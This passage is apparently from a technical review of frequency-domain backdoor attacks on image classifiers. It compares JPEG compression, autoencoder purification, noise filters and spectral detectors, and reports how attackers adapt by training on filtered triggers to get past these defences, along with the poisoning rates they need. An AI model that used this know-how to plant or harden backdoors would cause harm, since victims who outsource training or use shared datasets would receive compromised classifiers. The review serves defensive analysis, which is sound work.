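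Much larger autoencoders lose less. Many image generators use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard random distribution. *VIVAT* (2025) lists blurring and the loss of high frequencies as known weaknesses of VAEs and says that a heavier penalty removes more fine detail. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports that encoding and decoding real pictures with the VAE of the image generator PixArt removed about 0.2 dex of high-frequency power. A dex is a factor of ten, so about 63% of the power remained, or 79% of the amplitude.

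However, the high-frequency power in a reconstruction may not come from the original detail. VAE designers often add an adversarial loss, which rewards reconstructions that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. This reduces blurring, but the decoder may generate plausible texture where the original was lost. The reconstructions could then have normal high-frequency power even though the trigger is gone.

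The decoder's design also affects the spectrum of the output. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found that two common ways of enlarging the code back to full size distorted the spectrum, especially at high frequencies. Adding a training term that penalised differences from the spectrum of real pictures made the distortion much smaller.

Lieberman and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with JPEG. They tested two learned compressors, which are autoencoders that also round their codes and are trained to keep files small. At equal peak signal-to-noise ratios, the older compressor, SH NIC, made its largest errors at the highest frequencies, while JPEG's errors were concentrated in a ring at somewhat lower frequencies. When files were compressed further, SH NIC's errors spread to lower frequencies, whereas JPEG's grew larger within the same ring.

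The newer compressor, ELIC, spread its error fairly evenly over all frequencies, so learned compression does not always act as a simple low-pass filter. But relative to the image's own power, the error is still larger at high frequencies, where images have little power.

The same researchers also compressed deliberately corrupted pictures. On strong random noise with much high-frequency content, both learned compressors came closer to the clean originals than JPEG did. None of the methods removed artificial snow, which is mainly low-frequency. The linear analysis predicts this difference between noise and snow. However, a faint pattern that is the same in every picture is not random noise, and a classifier trained to recognise it may need very little of it.

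### Detail that the classifier needs

Lieberman and colleagues also measured how much compression lowers clean accuracy. They compressed ImageNet pictures and gave them to a ResNet-50 classifier that was 76% accurate on uncompressed ones. The typical pixel errors below, on a scale of 0 to 255, follow from the signal-to-noise ratios.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical pixel error | Accuracy with SH NIC | Accuracy with ELIC | Accuracy with JPEG |
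|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.93 dB | 3.6 | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| 32.97 dB | 5.7 | 64% | 64% | 70% |
| 31.17 dB | 7.0 | 58% | 57% | 66% |

At the same average error, the learned compressors reduce accuracy more than JPEG does, and the gap widens with stronger compression. Squared error measures how much a pixel changes, regardless of how useful that pixel is for telling a wolf from a husky.

Researchers disagree about how much useful information lies in the components that an autoencoder drops. Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. Accuracy was 45% when the images kept only the top components (90% of the pixel variance) and 55% when they kept only the bottom components (20%). They conclude that reconstruction favours the features least useful for recognition. Ramesh and colleagues object that a set of bottom components must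 include almost all the components to hold 20% of the variance, and that for a given number of components, the top ones are the most informative.

Their own tests fit both the accuracy losses above and this objection. An ImageNet classifier trained only on a band of high frequencies was 65% accurate, so those frequencies do contain useful information. But when the researchers removed the low frequencies at test time, the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary pictures fell to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. Ordinary classifiers thus rely mainly on the low frequencies, which an autoencoder keeps, and use the fine detail as a supplement. A victim who trains the classifier on reconstructions should lose less accuracy than one who puts an autoencoder in front of a finished model, because much of the information in the fine detail also exists at lower frequencies.

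### How the mechanism differs from JPEG's

Lieberman and colleagues note that a linear autoencoder resembles JPEG, since both represent the picture as waves and discard mostly the high-frequency ones. JPEG's rounding has a threshold, so an attacker can get a trigger through by making it stronger. A linear autoencoder removes any wave outside the circle of frequencies it keeps, however strong the wave is, so the attacker has to move the trigger to a lower frequency. Inside the circle, even the faintest trigger passes unchanged, whereas JPEG may still round it away. Nonlinear autoencoders have no such sharp cutoff, and a strong enough pattern may leave traces in their output.

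JPEG's step sizes are public and do not depend on the defender's data, whereas the detail an autoencoder removes depends on its training pictures, code size, architecture and training time. Two defenders with similar-looking networks can therefore remove different triggers. An autoencoder can also unexpectedly damage pictures unlike its training pictures. When Lieberman and colleagues added artificial fog to the ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 was 46% accurate without compression, 44% after mild JPEG compression and 28% after SH NIC at the same signal-to-noise setting. The low contrast of foggy pictures probably explains part of the larger drop after SH NIC, since faint detail contributes little to the squared error.

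Unlike JPEG, the autoencoder also needs clean pictures for training. This is awkward under dataset-only poisoning, where the most convenient source of training pictures is the poisoned dataset. If 5% of the pictures contain a trigger that shifts one coefficient by 30, the trigger adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 30² ≈ 43 to that coefficient's variance. If the coefficient's total variance then exceeds that of the weakest component in the code, the linear autoencoder drops that component and keeps the trigger.

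## Why these defences act on pixels rather than on the spectrum

Hammoud and Ghanem recommend autoencoders and JPEG because both change an image's frequency spectrum. A year later, in *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), including Ghanem, criticised the autoencoder defence for working in the spatial domain, which seems to contradict Hammoud and Ghanem's earlier reasoning.

They are describing different things. "Spatial" refers to the input and output, which are pixels in both cases, and "spectral" refers to the effect. Because the Fourier transform F is linear and reversible, a cleaning operation g that changes a picture x by g(x) − x changes its spectrum by

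F(g(x)) − F(x) = F(g(x) − x)

Any change to an image's pixels also changes its spectrum. Even Februus, which repaints a region of the picture, alters coefficients throughout the spectrum. JPEG computes frequency coefficients and rounds them, whereas an autoencoder never computes any and filters frequencies only as a by-product of its training. Hammoud and colleagues therefore call the autoencoder spatial but don't apply the word to JPEG.

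### Why the defender returns to pixels

A defence that returns pixels can be placed in front of the finished classifier without changing its parameters. Giving the classifier the spectrum directly would not work, because the first layer of an ordinary image classifier is designed for a grid of pixel values in which neighbours are related, and it could not extract useful features from DCT coefficients arranged in the same grid. The victim would have to train a new classifier, which is the work that outsourcing was meant to avoid.

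The defender could also transform the picture into the frequency domain, delete suspicious coefficients and transform it back, but would need to know which ones to delete. Hammoud and colleagues note that an attacker can use any frequency in any colour channel, so a simple low-pass, band-pass or high-pass filter may miss the trigger. JPEG and autoencoders also miss some triggers, but they don't require a list of suspicious coefficients. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise notes that purification by generative models can neutralise many invisible triggers without identifying them.

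Cleaning may also disturb a patch trigger, because the sharp edges of a small patch depend on high frequencies. The benefit is probably limited, because compression can blur the outline of a white square, but much of the square's brightness is in the low frequencies. The classifier may still respond to the bright spot that remains.

### Looking for triggers in the spectrum

Defenders would not need to clean pictures if they could recognise triggered ones by their spectra and reject them. Hammoud and Ghanem doubt that this would work because the attacker can choose which values to use. A detector that looks for a coefficient of 40 at a certain position will miss a trigger that sets it to 25. They did not test this argument, and the attacker's choice is limited because the values must be small enough to keep the trigger invisible but large enough for the network to learn it. Natural pictures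 also have so little strength at high frequencies that a modest addition may stand out.

A detector that learns what ordinary spectra look like doesn't need the attacker's values. Zeng, Park and colleagues built such a detector in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), before FTrojan and FIBA appeared. They examined eight triggers, including patches and blended pictures, and found that all added high-frequency content. Patches add it because they have sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds it by making neighbouring pixels less alike.

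Zeng and colleagues then trained a small network to distinguish the DCT spectra of clean pictures from those of pictures they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint blends. The training set included none of the triggers used for testing. Over three datasets, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 98% over seven triggers, while a detector trained on pixels averaged 26%. The pixels contain the same information, since the DCT is reversible, but the transform puts the high frequencies in fixed positions where a small network can easily find them.

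The detector also rejected about 2% of clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. These rates follow from the published accuracies, since half of each test set was clean. When Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the signs, it caught at least 96% of the pictures with each trigger but rejected about 63% of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced these false alarms to about 17%, but it also reduced detection of blended triggers from 96% to 46%.

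These triggers were not designed to evade a spectral detector, so the results don't answer Hammoud and Ghanem's objection. When Zeng and colleagues smoothed a trigger to remove its high frequencies, detection on traffic signs fell to 55% until they retrained the detector on that trigger. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kind of detector on several triggers. The detector caught 91.72% of pictures with a patch, but only 58.2% with FIBA and 49.96% with the paper's own trigger, DUBA, which hides fine detail from another picture in the victim picture, restores the victim picture's original Fourier amplitudes and then uses the DCT to blend the result with the clean picture.

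Gao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so these detection rates are hard to interpret. Catching half of the triggered pictures is no better than chance if the detector also flags half of the clean ones, but it is useful if only 1% of the clean ones are flagged.

*3S-Attack* (2025) reports much higher detection rates for FIBA, 99.98% on GTSRB and 98.76% on a set of animal pictures. Differences in FIBA's strength might explain the disagreement. The version used by Gao and colleagues was much fainter, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.56 decibels on ImageNet pictures, compared with 18.05 for the version that Hammoud and Ghanem measured. The detector missed *3S-Attack*'s own trigger, which changes very few frequency components. Neural Cleanse could still detect that attack, so another method may expose a trigger that is inconspicuous in the spectrum.

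*LADDER* (2024) proposes a simpler detector, which groups DCT coefficients by their distance from the lowest frequency and measures the slope of their average strength. On CIFAR-10, the slope was smaller for clean pictures than for pictures poisoned by any of the attacks compared. These were averages over 1,000 pictures, so they don't show how reliably the slope identifies a single triggered picture.

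### A linear detector against newer triggers

Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on the log Fourier amplitudes of each picture. They measured its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of triggered pictures it caught and the share of clean pictures it accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The triggers were a version of FTrojan that survives compression and two versions of an attack that hides its signal in how the encoder distributes compression errors over a grid.

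| Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved FTrojan | Same | 58.7% |
| Coarse grid (2×2) | Same | 86.9% |
| Fine grid (8×8) | Same | 71.0% |
| Fine grid (8×8) | Coarse grid (2×2) | 60.5% |
| Fine grid (8×8) | Preserved FTrojan | 52.5% |

The detector recognised part of a pattern it had been trained on but performed close to chance on a different attack. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the triggers would resist every detector adapted to them. A linear model may also be too simple for their 64 by 64 pictures. Zeng and colleagues found that linear detectors worked well only on pictures wider than about 160 pixels. On CIFAR-10, their linear detector caught 28% of pictures with a white patch, while a six-layer network caught 90.5%.

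Even a detector with a balanced accuracy of 86.9% would be awkward to use. If 100 of 10,000 pictures contained the trigger and the detector made errors equally often on triggered and clean pictures, it would flag 87 triggered pictures and about 1,300 clean ones. The defender would then have to decide what to do with all the flagged pictures, whereas a cleaning operation always returns a picture that the classifier can label.

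### Detecting the model's response

The attacker can choose the trigger's values freely, but the backdoored network still has to respond to them. Hammoud and colleagues' detector, FREAK, looks for that response. It calculates how strongly the predicted label's score depends on each Fourier amplitude of a picture and keeps the 5,000 most influential positions. It then measures how far their distribution over the spectrum is from the average for 32 clean pictures, and flags the picture if this distance falls outside the normal range, which is estimated from another 128 clean pictures.

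Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK with ResNet18 on ImageNet, using 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean pictures for each attack:

| Trigger | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| Hammoud and Ghanem's | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| Patch | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| Blended picture | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| Geometric warping | 2.34% | 1.95% |

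FREAK detects Hammoud and Ghanem's own trigger almost perfectly, although the attacker chose the trigger's values freely. FIBA is harder to detect because it uses low frequencies, which a clean network is also sensitive to. FREAK barely detects triggers made by blending or warping images. It also requires access to the model's gradients and a set of clean images.

The attacks in that test were older than FREAK, so their designers could not have prepared for it. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint high-frequency trigger that FREAK had trouble detecting on CIFAR-10, where the scores of clean and triggered pictures overlapped substantially. According to the paper, the trigger's amplitude is too low to produce the strong frequency anomaly that FREAK relies on.

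A defender can also inspect the model before it receives any triggered images. Hammoud and Ghanem suggest comparing its Fourier heatmap with a clean model's. In their examples, patch and blended triggers changed the heatmap considerably. Triggers at randomly chosen frequencies left scattered spots of high sensitivity, and triggers at the least sensitive frequencies raised sensitivity sharply. Their own attack caused only mild changes because it uses frequencies a clean model is already sensitive to.

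Hammoud and Ghanem show heatmaps but give no threshold or detection rate. A victim would also need a clean heatmap for comparison, and the most direct way to get one is to train a clean copy of the network, which someone who outsourced training for lack of computing power may be unable to do. The attacker also needs the right architecture, since Hammoud and Ghanem warn that a mask computed for another network may not keep the heatmap close to normal.

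### What the attacker can copy

A defence g that takes in pixels and returns an ordinary picture of the same size can be placed in front of any image classifier. For the same reason, an attacker can use it in training. An attacker who expects g can apply it to each triggered picture x′, keep the target label and add g(x′) to the training set, without changing the network's architecture. Hammoud and colleagues list this kind of augmented training as a weakness of both JPEG and autoencoder defences.

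An attacker can easily copy JPEG compression because it has few settings to guess. An autoencoder's parameters may be secret, but the attacker can train a similar autoencoder on similar pictures. The copy doesn't have to match exactly, as long as both autoencoders leave similar traces of the trigger.

Attackers can prepare for spectral detectors too. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) describes training a trigger generator so that a classifier of high-frequency artefacts accepts poisoned pictures as clean. To evade a detector this way, the attacker has to change the trigger, which may weaken it. Against a fixed g, the attacker can keep the original trigger and train the network on what remains of it after cleaning. This fails if g(x′) and g(x) are identical, because the network then receives the same input with and without the trigger and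 cannot learn to respond differently.

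## Tests against attackers who do not expect the defence

An attacker has to expect a filter in order to train on filtered pictures, but much of the published evidence comes from attackers who did not expect one. Researchers took an attack that already worked, added a filter and measured how well the attack still worked. Some filtered the pictures given to a finished model, while others filtered the poisoned training set before the victim's network learned from it.

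### Printed digits and an autoencoder

Liu and colleagues tested their autoencoder on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that had a single hidden layer of 300 units. The trigger was the digit 4 printed in a computer font. The training set contained 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s with the attacker's target label, a poisoning rate of 1.4%. Liu and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks, one for each target label, and a clean one for comparison. On average, the backdoored networks gave the target label to 99.2% of the printed 4s and classified 97.77% of the handwritten digits correctly.

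The autoencoder learned only from the handwritten digits. With it in place, 9.8% of the printed 4s still received the target label, which is about what one would expect if none of the attack survived. Each of the ten networks had a different target label, so whatever label a rebuilt 4 received was the target of exactly one of them. If all ten ignored the backdoor and gave each rebuilt 4 the same label, the average would therefore be 10%. The backdoored networks did in fact agree with the clean one on 96.8% of the printed 4s.

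Clean accuracy fell by 2.36 points on average, to 95.41%, so the error rate roughly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.6%. The clean network lost only 1.00 point with the same autoencoder. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the autoencoder may make handwriting look smoother and more like print, which would occasionally set off the backdoor. A victim who used a clean network to estimate the loss of accuracy would have underestimated it.

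The same researchers also tried two other defences. Decision trees used to detect unusual inputs flagged 99.8% of the printed 4s, but also 12.2% of the handwritten digits. Retraining the network on 12,000 correctly labelled digits reduced the attack success rate to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Unlike the autoencoder, retraining also requires labels and access to the network's parameters.

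The result is weak evidence about frequency triggers, because the printed 4s were entire images of an unfamiliar kind. The autoencoder distorted some of them so badly that a person could not tell which digit they showed.

### Frequency triggers on CIFAR-10

Hammoud and Ghanem tested JPEG and an autoencoder on ResNet18 models that they had backdoored with their own trigger, with FTrojan and with FIBA. They say they trained the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 but don't report its architecture or the size of its latent code. They write that the autoencoder "almost completely" deactivates the backdoor, and that the attack success rate drops to almost 0% "after 20% of JPEG compression".

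They do not define the 20% compression figure. They report a drop of 10 points in clean accuracy at 25% compression, so a higher number seems to mean stronger compression. The 20% is therefore probably not a quality factor of 20, but it could mean a quality factor of 80 or a reduction in file size. These settings can affect a faint trigger quite differently, so another group could not repeat the test exactly.

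The supplement gives the detailed results in a table that, as printed, contradicts the text. In the table, JPEG leaves the attack success rate at 83.15% for Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger and 82.05% for FTrojan. The autoencoder eliminates both attacks, but it also reduces the clean accuracy of both models to 0.00%.

A clean accuracy of zero is hard to believe, because random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, as would a network that gave every picture the same label. The FIBA model also kept a clean accuracy of 82.33% with the autoencoder. Most likely, two cells were swapped in each of the other two rows, so that 83.15% and 82.05% are clean accuracies after the autoencoder and the zeros are attack success rates after JPEG. The numbers would then match the text and the table's caption, which states that both defences could break these two attacks. They would also fit the arithmetic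 of JPEG rounding, which FTrojan is unlikely to survive. The preprint of Hammoud and Ghanem has the same values in the same cells.

This reading is an inference. The table below follows it, with asterisks on the figures that have changed places.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, JPEG | ASR, autoencoder | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, JPEG | Clean accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
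| Hammoud and Ghanem's | 99.44% | 0.00%* | 0.00% | 94.38% | 86.91% | 83.15%* |
| FTrojan | 100.00% | 0.00%* | 0.00% | 92.84% | 85.05% | 82.05%* |
| FIBA | 96.54% | 92.85% | 71.43% | 92.51% | 83.80% | 82.33% |

Even on this reading, an attack success rate of exactly zero is a little odd. A network that is 86.91% accurate mislabels about 13% of clean pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.5% of the pictures from other classes would be classified as the target class even without a backdoor. The true rates are probably slightly above zero, which would also fit the "almost" in the text.

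JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate of FIBA, whose trigger lies in the low frequencies that both filters preserve, by less than 4 percentage points. The autoencoder lowered it by 25 points, more than would be expected if it removed only high frequencies, but the attack still succeeded on seven out of ten images.

### The price in clean accuracy

JPEG reduced the clean accuracy of Hammoud and Ghanem's model by 7.47 points, and the autoencoder reduced it by 11.23. The model's error rate rose from 5.6% to 13.1% with JPEG and to 16.9%, about three times the original, with the autoencoder. The other two models had similar losses, between 7 and 11 points. The victim faces this higher risk of error on every picture, whether or not the model contains a backdoor.

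Suppose the model labels 10,000 pictures a day and one of them carries the trigger. JPEG prevents one planted error but causes about 750 ordinary ones, and the autoencoder causes about 1,120. Cleaning the pictures is worthwhile only if the planted error does several hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may be true for a face recognition system that unlocks a door, but it is very unlikely for software that sorts holiday photographs.

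A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the classifier labelled the triggered pictures correctly. Hammoud and Ghanem don't report how many it got right, but at best the share would be about the same as for clean pictures.

The losses are much larger than on MNIST, probably because CIFAR-10 pictures contain more detail that matters for the label. Some of the loss may also occur because these networks were not trained on cleaned pictures.

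JPEG and the autoencoder substantially reduce clean accuracy, but they did stop attacks that used high-frequency triggers, while several other defences failed against the same triggers. Wang and colleagues tried Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a suspect network under the guidance of a second network trained on a small clean dataset. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and reduced FTrojan's attack success rate only from 99.80% to 99.41%. They also tried STRIP, which superimposes clean pictures on each input and flags the input if the predicted label hardly changes. STRIP rejected 11% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures and still accepted 77% of the triggered ones. Hammoud and Ghanem pruned the neurons that were least active on clean pictures, and their backdoor kept working even after clean accuracy had dropped considerably.

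### Erased or only unrecognised

The attack success rate can be near zero for two reasons. The filter may have erased the trigger, so that a triggered picture and its clean original come out almost identical. Or some of the trigger may remain, but the network does not associate it with the target label because it learned only the complete pattern.

Once the attacker has delivered the model, the victim is equally well protected whether the filter removes the trigger completely or leaves a remnant too weak to activate the backdoor. The difference matters for the next attack, because an attacker who knows about the filter can reuse the same trigger only if the filter leaves some of it to train on.

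A test with an unprepared attacker cannot distinguish these cases, because it records only the network's label. Directly comparing the filtered versions of triggered and clean pictures could help, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Hammoud and Ghanem report such a comparison. The calculations for JPEG suggest that remnants are common in textured areas. Hammoud and Ghanem also made their backdoor work on compressed pictures by training on compressed triggers, so JPEG can't have erased the trigger completely.

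When a defence is tested against an attacker who does not expect it, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. FIBA was not designed to get past an autoencoder, but it still worked 71.43% of the time against one. An attacker who expected this autoencoder could always use the same attack, so the autoencoder would protect a victim no better.

### Filtering the training set

When the attacker only supplies data, the victim can filter the images before training. If part of the trigger survives, the victim's network learns it, even if the attacker has not prepared for the filter. Tests of this kind therefore show more about what a filter leaves behind.

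Wang and colleagues ran such a test on FTrojan with three common noise filters, none of them JPEG or an autoencoder. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A Wiener filter also averages, but smooths flat areas more than detailed ones. The table gives their results for these two filters on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset and CIFAR-10. The first row shows the backdoored models without a filter.

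| Filter and window | Signs: clean accuracy | Signs: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.63% | 99.25% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 90.81% | 8.45% | 69.72% | 26.38% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 89.20% | 6.40% | 53.21% | 19.48% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 92.87% | 3.54% | 70.24% | 9.16% |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 89.79% | 3.08% | 61.04% | 5.84% |

On CIFAR-10, even the smallest window lowers clean accuracy by about 16 points, and the larger Gaussian window lowers it by 33. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defender faces a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off is much milder on traffic signs, where the small Wiener filter reduces the attack success rate to 3.54% and lowers clean accuracy by less than 4 points, perhaps because a sign's shape and colours survive smoothing better than the texture of a cat or a frog.

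The third filter, BM3D, groups similar patches of a picture, transforms them together and discards weak coefficients. In all four BM3D tests, two on each dataset, the attack success rate fell below 20% and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, BM3D reduced clean accuracy far less than Gaussian or Wiener smoothing did. It also reduced it less than JPEG compression and autoencoders did in Hammoud and Ghanem's tests, although those tests used a different network and applied the filter to the inputs of an already trained model.

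The Gaussian filter clearly left part of the trigger in place on CIFAR-10. With a clean accuracy of 69.72%, ordinary errors would put only 3 to 4% of pictures in the target class, but 26.38% of the triggered ones ended up there. Part of the trigger survives because the filter weakens lower frequencies less. In each direction, a common 3 by 3 Gaussian filter gives a pixel twice the weight of each of its two neighbours, which multiplies a wave at index k of a 32-pixel block by cos²(πk/64). FTrojan's component at (31, 31) almost disappears, but the one at (15, 15) keeps about 30% of its amplitude. With the larger Wiener window, the attack success rate was 5.84%, close to the level of ordinary errors.

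It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues filtered the test pictures in any of these experiments, because they mention applying the filters only to the training data. If they didn't, the networks learned from blurred images and were tested on sharp ones. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from this mismatch, and a defender could regain it by filtering at both stages. Wang and colleagues were also presenting a new attack, so they had little reason to look for the best settings for a defender.

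### Squeezing poisoned pictures into a short code

Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, applied autoencoders to poisoned data, discarded the decoder and trained a classifier directly on the encoder's output, which in some tests was only two numbers per picture. Their triggers were small patches of pixels, not frequency patterns. The attacker could alter part of the dataset but knew nothing about the victim's model or training procedure.

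On MNIST, an encoder reduced each picture from 784 pixels to two numbers, and a classifier trained on those numbers was 95% accurate. When 5% of the training pictures carried the trigger and the target label, the attack success rate was 99%, with no loss of clean accuracy. With 0.5% of the training pictures poisoned, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels had a success rate of nearly 95%.

A four-pixel patch can still trigger the attack after an encoder reduces each picture to two numbers, even though a decoder could hardly redraw the patch from so little information. The encoder only has to map triggered pictures to a different region of the two-dimensional plane from clean ones, and the classifier can then learn to give that region the target label. Kreza and colleagues trained their encoders on the poisoned dataset, which allowed them to adapt to the trigger. Liu and colleagues had avoided this by using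 only clean digits.

With two numbers per picture, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, but the attack still succeeded up to 96% of the time when airplanes were the target class. The network could still recognise the patch even though it had lost most of its ability to tell a cat from a dog. The attack even worked when the attacker left all labels correct and added the trigger only to pictures already in the target class, succeeding about 50% of the time on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

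These results do not transfer directly to a defence that rebuilds the picture. The decoder receives only the code, so its output cannot reveal the trigger unless the code does. But the decoder may turn two different codes into nearly identical pictures, in which case the classifier would respond to both in the same way. A faint frequency trigger may also change the code less than a patch does. The experiment does show that a very short code can discard most of the picture without destroying the trigger.

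The compression method also mattered. Kreza and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with UMAP, which places similar pictures close together on a plane without training an autoencoder. The attacker then needed a 4-by-4-pixel patch in 12% of the training pictures to succeed 80% of the time. With correct labels, the attack succeeded only about 1% of the time.

Lengthening the autoencoder's code from two numbers to 128 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 50% to 68%, but it also made the attack more effective. The bird and frog classes had been hard to target with the two-number code. With the longer code, putting a 3-by-3-pixel patch in 2% of the training pictures was enough for attacks targeting either class to succeed more than 80% of the time.

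## Tests against attackers who train on compressed and reconstructed images

JPEG compression and the autoencoder stopped Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger when it was intact in all the poisoned training images. Testing against an attacker who also trains on filtered triggers helps to show whether a filter erases the trigger or only changes it into a form missing from the training data.

### Training on several versions of each picture

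Let x be a clean picture with the correct label y, and x′ a picture with the trigger. J stands for JPEG compression, R for reconstruction by an autoencoder and t for the target label. The attacker trains the network f to minimise

L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ [ ℓ(f(x′), t) + ℓ(f(J(x′)), t) + ℓ(f(R(x′)), t) ]

The first sum runs over the clean pictures and the second over the poisoned ones. The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the listed label.

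Suppose an ordinary backdoored network gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on the original triggered image, 0.05 on the compressed version and 0.02 on the reconstructed one. The three loss terms are then 0.01, 3.00 and 3.91. Nearly all the loss comes from the compressed and reconstructed versions, so further training mostly adjusts the network's response to them.

Hammoud and Ghanem propose this attack on their own defences. They say the attack embeds several versions of the backdoor in the model, and they compare it to adversarial training, in which a developer trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it resist such alterations.

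### What the network cannot learn

If J(x′) and J(x) are identical, the network has nothing to learn. Most filters probably leave some difference, and its size then limits the attack. Let D be the total variation distance between filtered triggered pictures and filtered clean ones. This is the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no test can produce between the two groups. Whether the network returns the target label is one such test, so

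(ASR after filtering) − (share of filtered clean pictures labelled t) ≤ D

Both rates refer to pictures outside the target class. If D is 0.3 and the network gives the target label to 2% of the filtered clean pictures (false alarms), the ASR cannot exceed 32%. This bound holds for every network and every poisoning rate. If the ASR is high and there are few false alarms, the filter must have left much of the trigger in place.

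### JPEG with a prepared attacker

Hammoud and Ghanem plotted attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy against the amount of compression. The ordinary model's backdoor broke down as soon as compression began. The model trained on compressed triggers kept an ASR above 80% even beyond 25% compression, where clean accuracy had fallen by 10 percentage points.

A defender who compresses more strongly to stop the prepared attacker therefore loses a lot of accuracy, and the attack still succeeds at least four times out of five. The compression scale is again undefined, but both models were tested with the same compression, so they can still be compared. The prepared network evidently learned to use the remnants that JPEG leaves in textured areas, which had no effect on the ordinary network.

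### The price in poisoned pictures

An attacker can't be sure that the victim will use a filter, so the intact trigger has to keep working too. Hammoud and Ghanem tested this by giving unfiltered triggered pictures to ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no augmentation | ASR, JPEG | ASR, autoencoder | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
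| 0.1% | 1.54% | 1.76% | 0.22% | 0.66% |
| 0.2% | 72.31% | 18.02% | 22.86% | 3.08% |
| 0.5% | – | 83.52% | 73.85% | 36.48% |
| 1.0% | 99.44% | 96.48% | 93.63% | 90.11% |
| 3.0% | 99.79% | 99.34% | 98.90% | 98.46% |

Clean accuracy stayed around 94% throughout. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, a backdoor that works fairly well without augmentation becomes ineffective with it. Augmentation lowers the attack success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and hardly at all at 3%.

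The likely reason is that the filtered copies count towards the poisoning rate. Hammoud and Ghanem don't say how they divided the poisoned pictures, but a rate of 0.2% means 100 pictures, and if half of them are compressed, only 50 show the intact trigger. One can check this guess against their results for models trained on intact triggers alone:

| Network | 50 intact | 100 with JPEG augmentation | 100 with autoencoder augmentation | 100 intact |
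|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.54% | 18.02% | 22.86% | 72.31% |
| ResNet34 | 0.83% | 2.86% | 0.88% | 66.46% |
| WideResNet34 | 84.91% | 86.59% | 89.01% | 96.89% |

In every row, the results of the augmented attacks are closer to the result for 50 intact pictures than to that for 100. VGG19 fits this pattern less well. Its ASR was only 1.62% with 200 intact pictures, but 86.15% with 500 pictures divided among all three versions, or about 167 of each. Either the filtered copies helped the network learn the intact trigger, or chance played a part.

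If this reading is right, an attacker who prepares for one filter needs about twice as many poisoned images, and one who prepares for two needs about three times as many. The increase hardly matters under outsourced training, but it matters more when the attacker has to plant the images in someone else's dataset, because each extra image gives somebody another chance to notice a wrong label.

### Where preparation costs more

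The results are less favourable to the attacker on GTSRB, the set of traffic signs. WideResNet34 is the clearest exception. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, again on unfiltered pictures:

| Poisoning rate | No augmentation | Autoencoder | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 97.43% / 98.61% | 95.72% / 80.75% | 96.96% / 97.64% | 93.84% / 80.16% |
| 1.0% | 96.87% / 99.76% | 92.15% / 46.95% | 93.03% / 43.81% | 92.30% / 88.45% |
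| 3.0% | 97.26% / 99.97% | 93.12% / 93.52% | 90.63% / 78.19% | 89.46% / 89.78% |

With JPEG augmentation, raising the poisoning rate from 0.4% to 1% lowered the attack success rate from 97.64% to 43.81%. Poisoning more images should not weaken a backdoor, and Hammoud and Ghanem report only one result per setting, so the drop may be due to chance variation in training. Chance is less likely to explain the loss of clean accuracy, because it appears with every kind of augmentation and mostly grows with the poisoning rate. At a 3% poisoning rate with both filters used for augmentation, the model mislabels 10.5% of clean signs, compared with 2.7% without augmentation.

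A victim who knows that a clean WideResNet34 reaches 97.76% on these signs would have good reason to reject a model that scores 89.46%. When training is outsourced, the attack depends on passing this accuracy check. On the same dataset, ResNet18 lost up to 4.5 points, ResNet34 about 3, and VGG19 less than one.

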